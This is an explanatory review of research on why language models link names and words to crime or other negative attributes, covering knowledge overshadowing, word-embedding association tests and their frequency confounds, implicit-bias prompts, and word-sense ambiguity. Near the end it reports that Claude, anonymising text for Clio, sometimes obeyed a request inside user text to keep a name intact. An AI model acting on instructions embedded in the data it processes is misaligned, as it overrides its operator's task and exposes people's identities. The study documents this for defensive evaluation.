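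Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested newer models on a task closer to mistaken identity. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. One illustration describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and asks whether it is Einstein or Fermi. With web search off, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

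Most of these errors do not come from a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact in 60.66% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist with little time to reason. More reasoning cut its error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%, although GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini got slightly worse. Supplying both scientists' profiles almost eliminated the errors.

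Fame doesn't explain these errors either, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suspect the errors come from links between particular people and particular institutions, prizes or fields. This explanation fits the errors, but they could not test it directly because they could not count those links in the companies' training data.

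### When a common fact hides a rarer one

A model may also make false statements even if it has read only true ones. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question outweighs another. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". The mention of North Korea led the model to the country's most prominent person, and the word "singer" had too little influence to rule him out.

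A follow-up by much the same team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured how this grows with the imbalance in the training text. They trained models on artificial statements in two sets. The statements in both sets shared most of their words, but one distinguishing part led to a different ending. If the common set has *m* statements and the rare set *n*, the imbalance is *P* = *m*/*n*, which they varied from 2:1 to 100:1. They then took the rate at which a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt and divided it by the rate at which it gave that ending where it belonged. This relative error rate, *R*, followed the rule

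*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c)

where α and *P*c are constants. Under this rule, every doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount, α log 2. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as going from 50:1 to 100:1, so much of the harm comes early.

The same form of rule held for the length of the prompt relative to its distinguishing part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and one distinguishing word, "singer", so its ratio is 7. A longer prompt with the same distinguishing word produces more errors. The rule also held for model size, with larger models making more errors. The researchers used these rules to predict error rates in models they had trained further on ordinary-language tasks, and the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate.

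Co-occurrence could explain the false accusation against Brian Hood. Many of the people named in reports of a bribery scandal are suspects, and the word "whistleblower" may be all that distinguishes Hood from them. This is a conjecture, since nobody has counted the reports or tested the model that produced the accusation.

The strongest sign that the rarer fact is still in the model comes from an attempt to recover it. The team removed the neglected word from a prompt, recorded the model's prediction, and subtracted that from its prediction for the full prompt. In a version of Meta's Llama 2, this raised the share of correct answers on the artificial statements from 20.8% to 46.8%, which is still less than half.

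The evidence about real people is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, for outstanding black scientists. Its answers included two white men, an Asian physicist and an actress. The training text had 120,650 mentions on the non-black side of the comparison and 15,204 on the black side, a ratio of about eight to one. The researchers selected this question and a few others to illustrate the effect, and they did not alter OLMo's training text to see whether the answers changed.

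Their finding about size comes from fairly small models. The largest in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the Tsinghua team's had fewer than two billion. Some commercial models had low error rates in Hu and colleagues' test, which suggests that the trend may not continue indefinitely, particularly once a model reasons before answering.

### Mental illness in the company of guns

Long before these experiments, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google studied which words appear alongside mentions of mental illness in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They used online comments that people had labelled for toxicity (roughly, abusiveness) and for mentions of disability. They compared the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness with others that did not, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in both groups. They then scored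 each word by how over-represented it was in the comments that mentioned mental illness, with scores above 1.96 counting as statistically significant. "Treatment" scored 9.6 and "medication" 6.2, as one might expect, but "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2.

The researchers balanced the groups by repeating toxic comments until 1,030 of them became 3,859, which probably makes the scores look more certain than they are. The scores also share a weakness with all such counts, because a comment that blames shootings on mentally ill people and a comment that objects to this both add to the link with "guns".

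The same paper reports that two Google models were biased against the group. Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive comments, gave "I am a person with mental illness" a toxicity score of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.08 for "I am a person" and 0.03 for "I am a tall person". A website that used the tool to filter comments could have blocked comments in which people described themselves. The researchers also had the BERT model fill in the blank in sentences such as "a person with depression is ___". For most of the disability phrases, it produced negative words more often than it did for phrases that mentioned no disability.

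Hutchinson and colleagues say only that the associations in the comments "may be contributing" to these results. They are right to be cautious, because Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia. It cannot have learned the associations from these comments, though its training text may have contained similar ones. A year later, *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) repeated the finding about guns, homelessness and drugs, and described research on disability as still relatively unexplored. Wang, Tong and their colleagues later ran the kind of test that was missing in 2020, changing the pairings and checking the model, but they used birthplaces, employers and other neutral facts. A similar test for mental illness would require training two models that differ only in whether the links to guns and homelessness were removed from their training text,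 then comparing their output about a person with a diagnosis.

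## What do embedding association tests measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Measuring which words lie close together in a finished model is faster and takes much less computation than training two models to trace a single association. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to do this. Later researchers adapted it to whole sentences and then to chatbots.

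The WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words. If someone sorts faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. In place of reaction times, the WEAT uses the similarity between word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

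### From similarity to a score

The test needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as two groups of first names. It also needs two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

Here cos is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A name with a positive *s* lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size, *d*, then compares the two groups:

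*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across both groups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Emily scores 0.10 and Greg 0.06, while Lakisha scores −0.04 and Jamal 0.00. The first pair averages 0.08 and the second −0.02, so the gap is 0.10. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.062, which makes *d* about 1.6. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* above 0.8 large.

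But the gap itself is small, and a much smaller one could have given the same *d*. If we divide all four scores by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.01, the standard deviation shrinks with it, and *d* is still 1.6. A large *d* means that the two groups overlap little, but they may still be very close together. A large *d* also doesn't show which side of zero the groups are on. If we add 0.20 to every score, all four names lie closer to the pleasant words, and *d* remains 1.6.

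A permutation test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. The researcher pools the names, divides them into two equal groups in different ways, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. There are only six ways to divide four names, and the real division has the largest gap of the six. A random division would match it one time in six, which is far from statistically significant despite the large *d*. With 32 names on each side, as in the original study, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ divisions, so chance is much easier to rule out.

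### The original results for names

Caliskan and colleagues compared typically European American names with typically African American ones in GloVe, an embedding its developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Names | Attribute words | *d* | *p* below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 per group, from a psychology study | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 16 per group, from a hiring study | the same words | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
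| 16 per group, from a hiring study | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |

In all three comparisons, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words. The word lists appear in an earlier version of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The longer unpleasant list includes "murder", "assault" and "jail", but also "cancer", "grief", "poverty" and "vomit". A high *d* therefore does not show that the embedding links a group's names to crime. Text about people who are ill, poor or bereaved could also have moved the names toward the unpleasant words.

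The tiny *p*-values also don't show that the results would hold for other names or other text. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in these tests are words, not people. The permutation test shows only that an arbitrary division of the same names would be unlikely to produce a result this strong.

Their best argument that the method picks up something real is a comparison with outside data. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name leaned towards female words in the same embedding had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation, which random noise would not produce. But the comparison also shows that the method picks up accurate statistics as well as prejudices, and the score gives no way to tell them apart.

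Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also say that comparisons between single words are noisy because most words have several meanings, so they compare sets of words taken from published psychology studies. Using published sets keeps researchers from choosing words to suit a conclusion, and using many words averages out stray meanings that shift the result in different directions. The method works less well for a name such as Kenya, which is on the hiring study's list of African American names. The embedding has one list of numbers for both the woman's name and the country, and those numbers may well mostly reflect news about the country.

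### Tracing a score to its documents

An embedding is learned from text, so it should be possible to find the texts responsible for a score. One could remove an article, retrain the embedding and see how much *d* changes, but no one can do this for every article in a large newspaper archive. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to estimate the change without retraining. GloVe learns from a table of how often words appear near each other. The method subtracts one article's contribution from this table and estimates how far the vectors of the tested words would move.

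They then checked the estimates by removing groups of articles and retraining the embedding. The estimates matched the real changes almost perfectly (*r*² of at least 0.985). In twenty years of the *New York Times*, science words were closer to male words and arts words to female ones, with a *d* of 1.14. Removing the 0.07% of articles that contributed most to this score reversed the association. Removing articles at random rarely made a significant difference.

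This is causal evidence, and the score clearly depends on what the articles are about. Most of the influential articles make sense. One that raised the score listed the new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, and another that lowered it was about obstacles facing women in astronomy.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only words with similar meanings. Embeddings place two words close together if they appear near similar words, even if the two never appear together. If Maren Oldacre's court reports always used "embezzled" and "swindled" instead of "fraud", her surname could still end up near "fraud". A researcher who counted only the articles containing both "Oldacre" and "fraud" would miss the connection.

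Brunet and colleagues also found that the rarer a word was, the more its position shifted when they removed articles, so a few articles containing a rare word such as "hers" could change the overall score. They didn't test personal names, but most surnames are much rarer than "hers", so their positions are probably even less stable.

Scores also vary with the collection of text and from one training run to the next. For musical instruments and weapons, Caliskan and colleagues found a *d* of 1.53 in web text. Brunet and colleagues got 1.32 from the *New York Times*, but only 0.11 from Simple English Wikipedia, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 between training runs.

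### The problem of rare names

A more serious objection is that a name may lie close to unpleasant words simply because it is rare. People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. Rare names may therefore end up close to unpleasant words, whatever people write about those who have them.

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained an embedding for each area and ran the WEAT on Black and White names. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also had more implicit bias among residents who had taken the psychological test, with a correlation of 0.23. But once the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the correlation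 fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. None of the correlations with the other four measures, such as residential segregation, remained significant either.

Even in the first results, areas where surveys found more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, the opposite of what a measure of prejudice should show. Name frequency could explain this, because Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live.

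The correction doesn't eliminate every relationship. The corrected coefficient for segregation was −0.12, the same size as one that had been significant with a set of standard controls. Still, the study gives a strong reason not to rank cities, newspapers or periods by their WEAT scores without checking how common the names are. Van Loon and colleagues also cite a 2021 study that Caliskan, one of the WEAT's inventors, wrote with Wolfe. It found that the scores of minority names were closely related to their frequency.

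Valentini and colleagues gave a more direct demonstration in 2022, using gender instead of race. They randomly shuffled the words in a collection of text and still found that common and rare words got systematically different bias scores. Shuffling destroys any real link between words, so these differences could only come from the method.

A defender of the WEAT can reply that researchers can correct for word frequency. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring it and controlling for it, or using embeddings designed to remove its influence. Brunet and colleagues' experiment also shows that frequency cannot fully explain the score, at least for science and gender, because the articles that changed it had relevant content. The reply is weaker for the original results on names, because Caliskan and colleagues did not match the names for frequency. They dropped African American names that were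 too rare, then dropped the same number of European American names at random. Some of the *d* of 1.41 may therefore reflect the rarity of the names, but it is unclear how much.

### Putting the words into sentences

A word's embedding in a language model, unlike in GloVe, depends on the surrounding text, so a tester has to choose a sentence to put the word in. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) uses sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is a" followed by the test word, as *MABEL* (2022) describes. SEAT then compares the sentence embeddings as the WEAT compares word embeddings.

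*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which introduced SEAT, reported many significant effects but also erratic ones, and warned that the results might not extend beyond the words and sentences tested. It suggested two reasons: the supposedly empty sentences may carry meaning for the model, and cosine similarity may be a poor way to compare sentences.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and calls SEAT ineffective for Google's BERT model. Part of its reasoning is that SEAT found no significant bias in four of six tests after an attempt to remove BERT's bias. This is unconvincing, because the attempt might have worked. The paper's better evidence is that SEAT's results became erratic when the sentences contained more context, so a tester could get a different result by adding a few words.

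Doubts about cosine similarity have since grown. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites research on anisotropy, the tendency of a model's embeddings to bunch together in a few directions. If almost every pair of words has a high cosine similarity, the small differences between pairs may have little to do with meaning. Some researchers instead choose one direction in the embedding space, such as pleasantness, and measure only how far each word lies along it.

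Guo and Caliskan designed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) in 2021 to account for how the choice of sentence affects results. It collects many naturally occurring sentences for each word, calculates an effect size for a random selection of them, and repeats this many times. It then combines the results, much as medical researchers combine results from clinical trials. The findings therefore include how much the association varies between contexts. But the combined score is an average, and when an employer asks a model about an applicant, the association in that particular context may be much stronger or weaker.

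### Chatbots that pass direct tests

Companies seldom let outsiders see their chatbots' internal embeddings, and they train the chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore turned the association test into a prompt. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standard tests of open bias, which it mostly passed. For example, when a question about two people didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

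Their own test looks more like a word game. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + the same share for the second label − 1

A score of 1 means the model sorted every word according to the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another run, it wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, for a score of 1.

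The researchers ran 33,600 prompts on eight models and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 topics. Race produced the strongest results, but mainly when the label was the word "black". Names of African and Arab origin produced smaller effects, and names of Asian and Hispanic origin showed no bias. The most alarming figures therefore come from tests that used no names, which matters for anyone judged by their name. The results also don't show how much of the effect comes from the other meanings of "black".

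Bai and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with embedding tests, using two separate OpenAI embedding models because they could not access GPT-4's embeddings. The correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. The two methods seem to agree fairly well about which stereotypes are strong, but much less well about any single prompt. GPT-4's scores also correlated with its choices in decision tasks, though the researchers had designed those tasks to match the word lists.

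As with *d*, a score near 1 does not necessarily mean a strong association. The prompt asks for one label or the other after every word, so the model cannot indicate a slight preference. The model also predicts each label from text that includes its earlier answers, so if it happens to put "black" after the first two negative words, it may continue the pattern.

Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, made a broader objection to an earlier version of the study. Safety training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompts, but there are enormously many others. With no agreed way of sampling them, it isn't hard to find some that produce a large effect. Bai and colleagues varied the wording, the word order and the words themselves, so one odd phrase is unlikely to explain their results. But every variation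 used the same word-association task, which few people give a chatbot. Jessica suggests focusing on common uses of models, such as ranking job applicants.

### What happens when the model reasons first

The eight models in that study are now old, and newer ones often generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) examines whether this changes the result. Apsel and Jones ran 15 of the tests 50 times on each of four model families from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning. The table gives the average scores for two of the tests. In the guilt test, the labels were "White" and "Black", and the words included "innocent" and "criminal". In the skin-tone test, the labels were "light" and "dark", and the words were pleasant or unpleasant.

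| Model family | Guilt, without reasoning | Guilt, with reasoning | Skin tone, without reasoning | Skin tone, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.998 | 0.094 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Claude | 0.978 | 0.160 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Gemini | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| Llama | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Reasoning almost eliminated the link between race and guilt in GPT and Claude, and it reduced their scores for the link between mental illness and danger to about zero. The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. The Llama result is not very informative because the researchers instructed the model to think step by step but write only the answers, which left it no room to reason. Gemini did have a working reasoning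 mode, but its average score across all the tests hardly changed.

The skin-tone scores barely changed in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "light" and "dark" have common meanings unrelated to people. For example, a model might put "dark" after "grief" because writers often describe grief as dark. If they are right, a score of 0.998 on the skin-tone test may have little to do with skin colour.

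A second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore". They are neutral in themselves, but "cause" tends to appear near words for damage and illness, and "restore" near words for health and peace. The models showed these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them, so it doesn't seem to stop models from relying on co-occurrence in general. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may lead models to apply the values that developers train them to follow, which cover race but not the word "cause". They also caution that a lower score may only mean that a model does better on this test.

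Other studies suggest that the associations persist in newer models and extend to other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in the word game they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in English and Spanish. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language that borrows many words from migrant communities' languages. The models linked its vocabulary to people with a migration background, and larger and newer models did so more strongly.

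That link is partly correct, and the Dutch participants in the study also made it. A larger model may simply have learned more about who uses Straattaal. A model could still use that information to stigmatise someone, for example by inferring from an applicant's slang that he was likely to be a criminal, but a word-association score can't show whether it would. Oldenhof and colleagues also warn against taking the word "implicit" too psychologically. For a language model, it means that the test is indirect, not that the model has an unconscious mind.

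### What a score says about one person

Suppose someone wants to use the WEAT to find out whether an embedding associates Maren Oldacre with crime. The embedding would have one list of numbers for "Oldacre", shared by everyone with that surname, or none if the name is too rare. The test's effect size, *d*, can't show how much "Oldacre" differs from a colleague's surname in its association with crime. Ethayarajh and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that with only one word on each side, *d* is at its maximum however small the difference. With two scores, the standard deviation is the gap between them multiplied by a constant, so dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels it out.

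A better test would be to calculate *s* for "Oldacre", with crime words as one attribute set and ordinary words as the other, and compare it with the scores for many equally rare surnames. But a high score, like a high PMI, would not show whether Oldacre was a reporter or a defendant, or that a chatbot would accuse her.

We can conclude even less about an individual from group scores. In the invented example, *d* is 1.6, yet Jamal's own score is 0.00, which means his name is exactly as close to the pleasant words as to the unpleasant ones. The *d* shows only that the names in his group lie, on average, further towards the unpleasant words than the names in the other group. It doesn't show that his own name does, let alone that anything bad is true of him. Similarly, if a chatbot puts "Black" after "criminal" in every run, that is a good reason to test how it handles a job application from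 someone called Jamal, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would treat him any differently from Greg.

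## What happens when a word has more than one meaning?

When GPT-4 wrote "black" after every negative word in the association game, the word could have meant a race or a colour. It also describes illegal markets, low moods and grim jokes. These uses have nothing to do with race, but they could still affect a score that researchers treat as a measure of racial prejudice.

### One list of numbers for every sense

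Older embeddings such as GloVe have a single vector, or list of numbers, for all the uses of "black". Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector contains. Suppose someone marked every use of an ambiguous word with its sense and then trained a separate vector for each sense. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, the word's ordinary vector would be close to a weighted average of the sense vectors:

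word vector ≈ [*f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂)] × sense 1 + [*f*₂/(*f*₁ + *f*₂)] × sense 2

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the number of times each sense occurs. To test the formula, the researchers merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up ambiguous ones. GloVe's vectors for these words had an average cosine similarity to the predicted vectors of 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

Suppose 30% of the uses of "black" in a collection refer to race and 70% to colours, markets, moods and so on. If we measure closeness to pleasant words with a dot product, the word's score is the average of the scores for these two groups, weighted by their shares. If the racial sense is neutral (0) and the other uses score −0.10, the combined score is −0.07, which a tester could mistake for racial prejudice. Conversely, if the racial sense scores −0.14 and the other uses score 0.06, the combined score is zero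 and the tester would miss the prejudice.

The mix of meanings in a word's embedding depends on the source text. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) trained embeddings on YouTube comments and used each one to complete the analogy "black is to slave as white is to". Embeddings from comments on Fox News and CNN videos gave "slavemaster", but one from comments on chess videos gave "slave". In chess, black and white are the two sides, and people write much the same things about both.

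In June 2020, YouTube blocked chess presenter Antonio Radić's channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within a day. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that a reference to black against white had caused the block. The incident led Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh to run two hate-speech detectors on 681,995 chess comments. They checked 1,000 of the flagged comments by hand and judged 82.4% of them to be false alarms. Many of the comments also mention attacks and threats, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms came from "black" or "white".

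### Scoring each sense separately

One way to avoid the mixing is to give each sense its own vector and test them separately. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, did this with two sets of sense embeddings, LMMS and ARES. WordNet, an electronic dictionary, has a code for each sense of a word, and the researchers assigned these codes to their test words by hand. They also wrote sentence templates that make the intended sense clear:

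- For race and colour, "Black people are friendly" or "arrogant", and "The black dress is elegant" or "ugly".
- For nationality and language, "Japanese people are nice" or "stupid", and "Japanese language is easy to understand" or "difficult to understand".
- For nouns and verbs, "She is a talented engineer" and "She used novel material to engineer the bridge", each with a version about a man.

For comparison, they averaged each word's sense vectors to imitate an ordinary embedding. They weighted every sense equally because data on how often each sense occurs is scarce, so the result isn't quite the mixture that Arora and colleagues describe. In the table, scores further from zero mean more bias.

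| Sense tested | LMMS, senses combined | LMMS, this sense alone | ARES, senses combined | ARES, this sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" as a race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| "Black" as a colour | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| Nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| Language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| Occupation as a noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Occupation as a verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

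These results weakly support the idea that ambiguity can hide bias. In ARES, combining the senses slightly lowers the score for "black" as a race, and in both sets it lowers the gender bias of occupation nouns. The evidence is clearer that ambiguity makes a harmless sense look biased. In LMMS, the colour sense scores 1.64 alone, but the combined vector scores 5.36, which is higher than either sense's own score. The combined score here is therefore not just an average of the two.

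These results don't show that ambiguity creates prejudice, because the racial sense of "black" scores high on bias even when it has its own vector. That bias must have another source, presumably the text about Black people.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated some of the original embedding association tests and got larger effects with sense vectors. However, for each pair of words they used the two senses that were closest together, and picking the best match may have raised the scores. They left out the tests that use personal names because LMMS and ARES don't cover those names.

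They then tested the language model BERT on their sentences, counting how often it gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart. They subtracted 50 percentage points from the result, so that zero meant no preference. The smaller version of BERT scored 10.19 for "black" as a race and −6.64 for "black" as a colour. The larger version scored −17.59 for race and −8.88 for colour, so it usually preferred "friendly" to "arrogant". BERT's scores therefore differed between the two senses, but whether the score for race was positive or negative depended on the size of the model.

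The sentences about race also have no matching versions about white people. If a model assigns "arrogant" a higher probability than "friendly" after any group's name, the test will still score it as biased against Black people. BERT dates from 2018, so these figures are best treated as historical. Newer models need different tests, including tests of their internal workings.

### Looking for the senses inside a model

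Once a language model's layers have added context, "black" in "the black dress" should have a different internal state from "black" in "black voters". Researchers can look for this difference with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that splits a model's internal activity into features. It rewrites the activity at each token as a sum:

activity ≈ baseline + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

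The autoencoder has many more directions than the activity has numbers. For example, it might have 24,576 directions for the 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activity accurately and penalises it for using large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to a single concept.

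*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests sparse autoencoders on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half, as with "space" for astronauts and the "space" between someone's teeth. A good autoencoder's strongest feature for the word should be the same in both sentences if the sense is the same, and different if the sense changes.

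Three publicly released autoencoders mostly failed the second part of the test. When a word was used in two different senses, the strongest feature differed only 38% of the time in the autoencoder for GPT-2 small, 32% for Pythia 70M and 30% for Gemma 2 2B. When the sense was the same, the strongest feature matched in 94%, 72% and 74% of pairs. But the test looks only at the strongest feature, and it may be that this feature represents the word itself while weaker ones represent its sense.

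An autoencoder can also merge senses that the model's activity keeps apart. Levinson (2026) found in *MetaSAEs* that an ordinary autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B had one feature for both baked cookies and the cookies that track people online. He then trained another autoencoder on the same, unchanged model, adding a penalty for directions that could easily be rebuilt from a small set of shared ones. This autoencoder had one feature for baking and two for web tracking. Levinson chose such cases because they split well, and the average gain was small. In GPT-2 large, a score for how well a written description predicts a feature's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248.

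Minegishi and colleagues also found that, from about the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, different senses more often had different strongest features. Within the fourth layer, the output of attention separated the senses better than the output of the MLP. We would expect this if attention gradually brings in context, but the measure is seriously flawed because an autoencoder that activated features at random would score almost 100% on it. The experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa, who held sense-specific neurons at their average, is better evidence that GPT-2 uses the distinction.

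### When there is too little context

The layers can't add context that the prompt doesn't contain. A word-association prompt is little more than a list, so it gives the model little context for telling whether "black" refers to a person. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined how Meta's Llama 3 handles this ambiguity, comparing the base model with the aligned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

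Alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.13% when the 70-billion-parameter models were asked directly whether they agreed with stereotypes about "black". But when the models were asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", alignment increased the share of pairings that linked "black" to the negative, guilty or weapon words from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

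The aligned model's result hardly changed, at 93.6%, when the prompt said that the words were colours. It fell to 38.5% when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. The model therefore seemed to treat "black" as a colour unless something pointed to a person.

The researchers checked this in the smaller, eight-billion-parameter models with activation patching. They copied the internal activity for "black" or "white" from an association prompt into a question asking whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this raised the probability of "color" relative to "race" by 0.188, almost exactly as much as activity from prompts explicitly about colour (0.189). Activity from prompts with names shifted the relative probability towards "race" by 0.345. The base model leaned only slightly towards race in every case.

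They then replaced the activity for the two words with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white." Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the change worked best in the early layers. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as races reduced the figure to 42.4%. The first intervention is cleaner because many of the training examples, such as one that mentions corporate bias, may also have taught the model about discrimination.

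This is causal evidence that the sense a model assigns to "black" affects its answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's safeguards activate only when the model represents race, but they didn't observe the safeguards directly. They also count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. A model that takes "black" as a colour might pair it with "revolver" because many guns are black, and with "unpleasant" because English speakers often use darkness as a metaphor for bad things. If so, part of the 91.4% reflects what the model has learned about a colour. The researchers say the root causes of these associations are still poorly understood.

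### Names that look like something else

Names can be ambiguous too, and a model that doesn't recognise a name can't protect the person who has it. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite is close to the mineral name adamite. They excluded names that exactly matched something else, so their main results don't cover people called Paris or Jordan.

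The researchers put the names into short passages that could be about a person or a thing. In one passage, there are "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and the culprit had probably been there for a few days. GPT-4o helped write the passages, two people checked that both readings made sense, and the researchers kept five for each category. They then asked 12 language models to find the personal information.

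GPT-5 found 97.4% of 200 popular American first names but only 72% of the ambiguous names, and 12% of those that resembled minerals. GPT-5 mini found 86% of the ambiguous names. Newer models have closed much of the gap, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash finding 92% to 93%. The task is also hard for people. In a survey of 204 volunteers, respondents recognised about two-thirds of a selection of names that models often missed, and they mistook 40% of the places, minerals and other non-human controls for people.

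Companies use language models to remove names from medical records, legal summaries and chat logs, so a missed name can reveal someone's identity. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts used in Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models without identifying them. Ambiguous names remained in 3.92% of summaries. The share rose to 18.20% when the user's text included a request to keep the name intact, because Claude sometimes followed the request as if it were addressed to the tool.

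The popular names remained in about 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some, such as Austin and Virginia, are also place names. This is the study's only evidence about names that exactly match another word or name, and it suggests that such matches can cause problems even when the name is common.

Leaking a person's name is a different harm from falsely accusing them. But a chatbot has to recognise that it is writing about a person before it can be careful about accusing them. It might therefore be less careful when it mistakes someone's name for the name of a mineral, though nobody seems to have tested this.

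### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to connect a word's non-human sense to a harmful statement about a named person, either. The Llama 3 study comes closest, but its output was word pairs. The chess comments are closer to real life, since calling a comment hate speech reflects badly on whoever wrote it, but Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh did not replace "black" with another word to see whether the comments would still be flagged.

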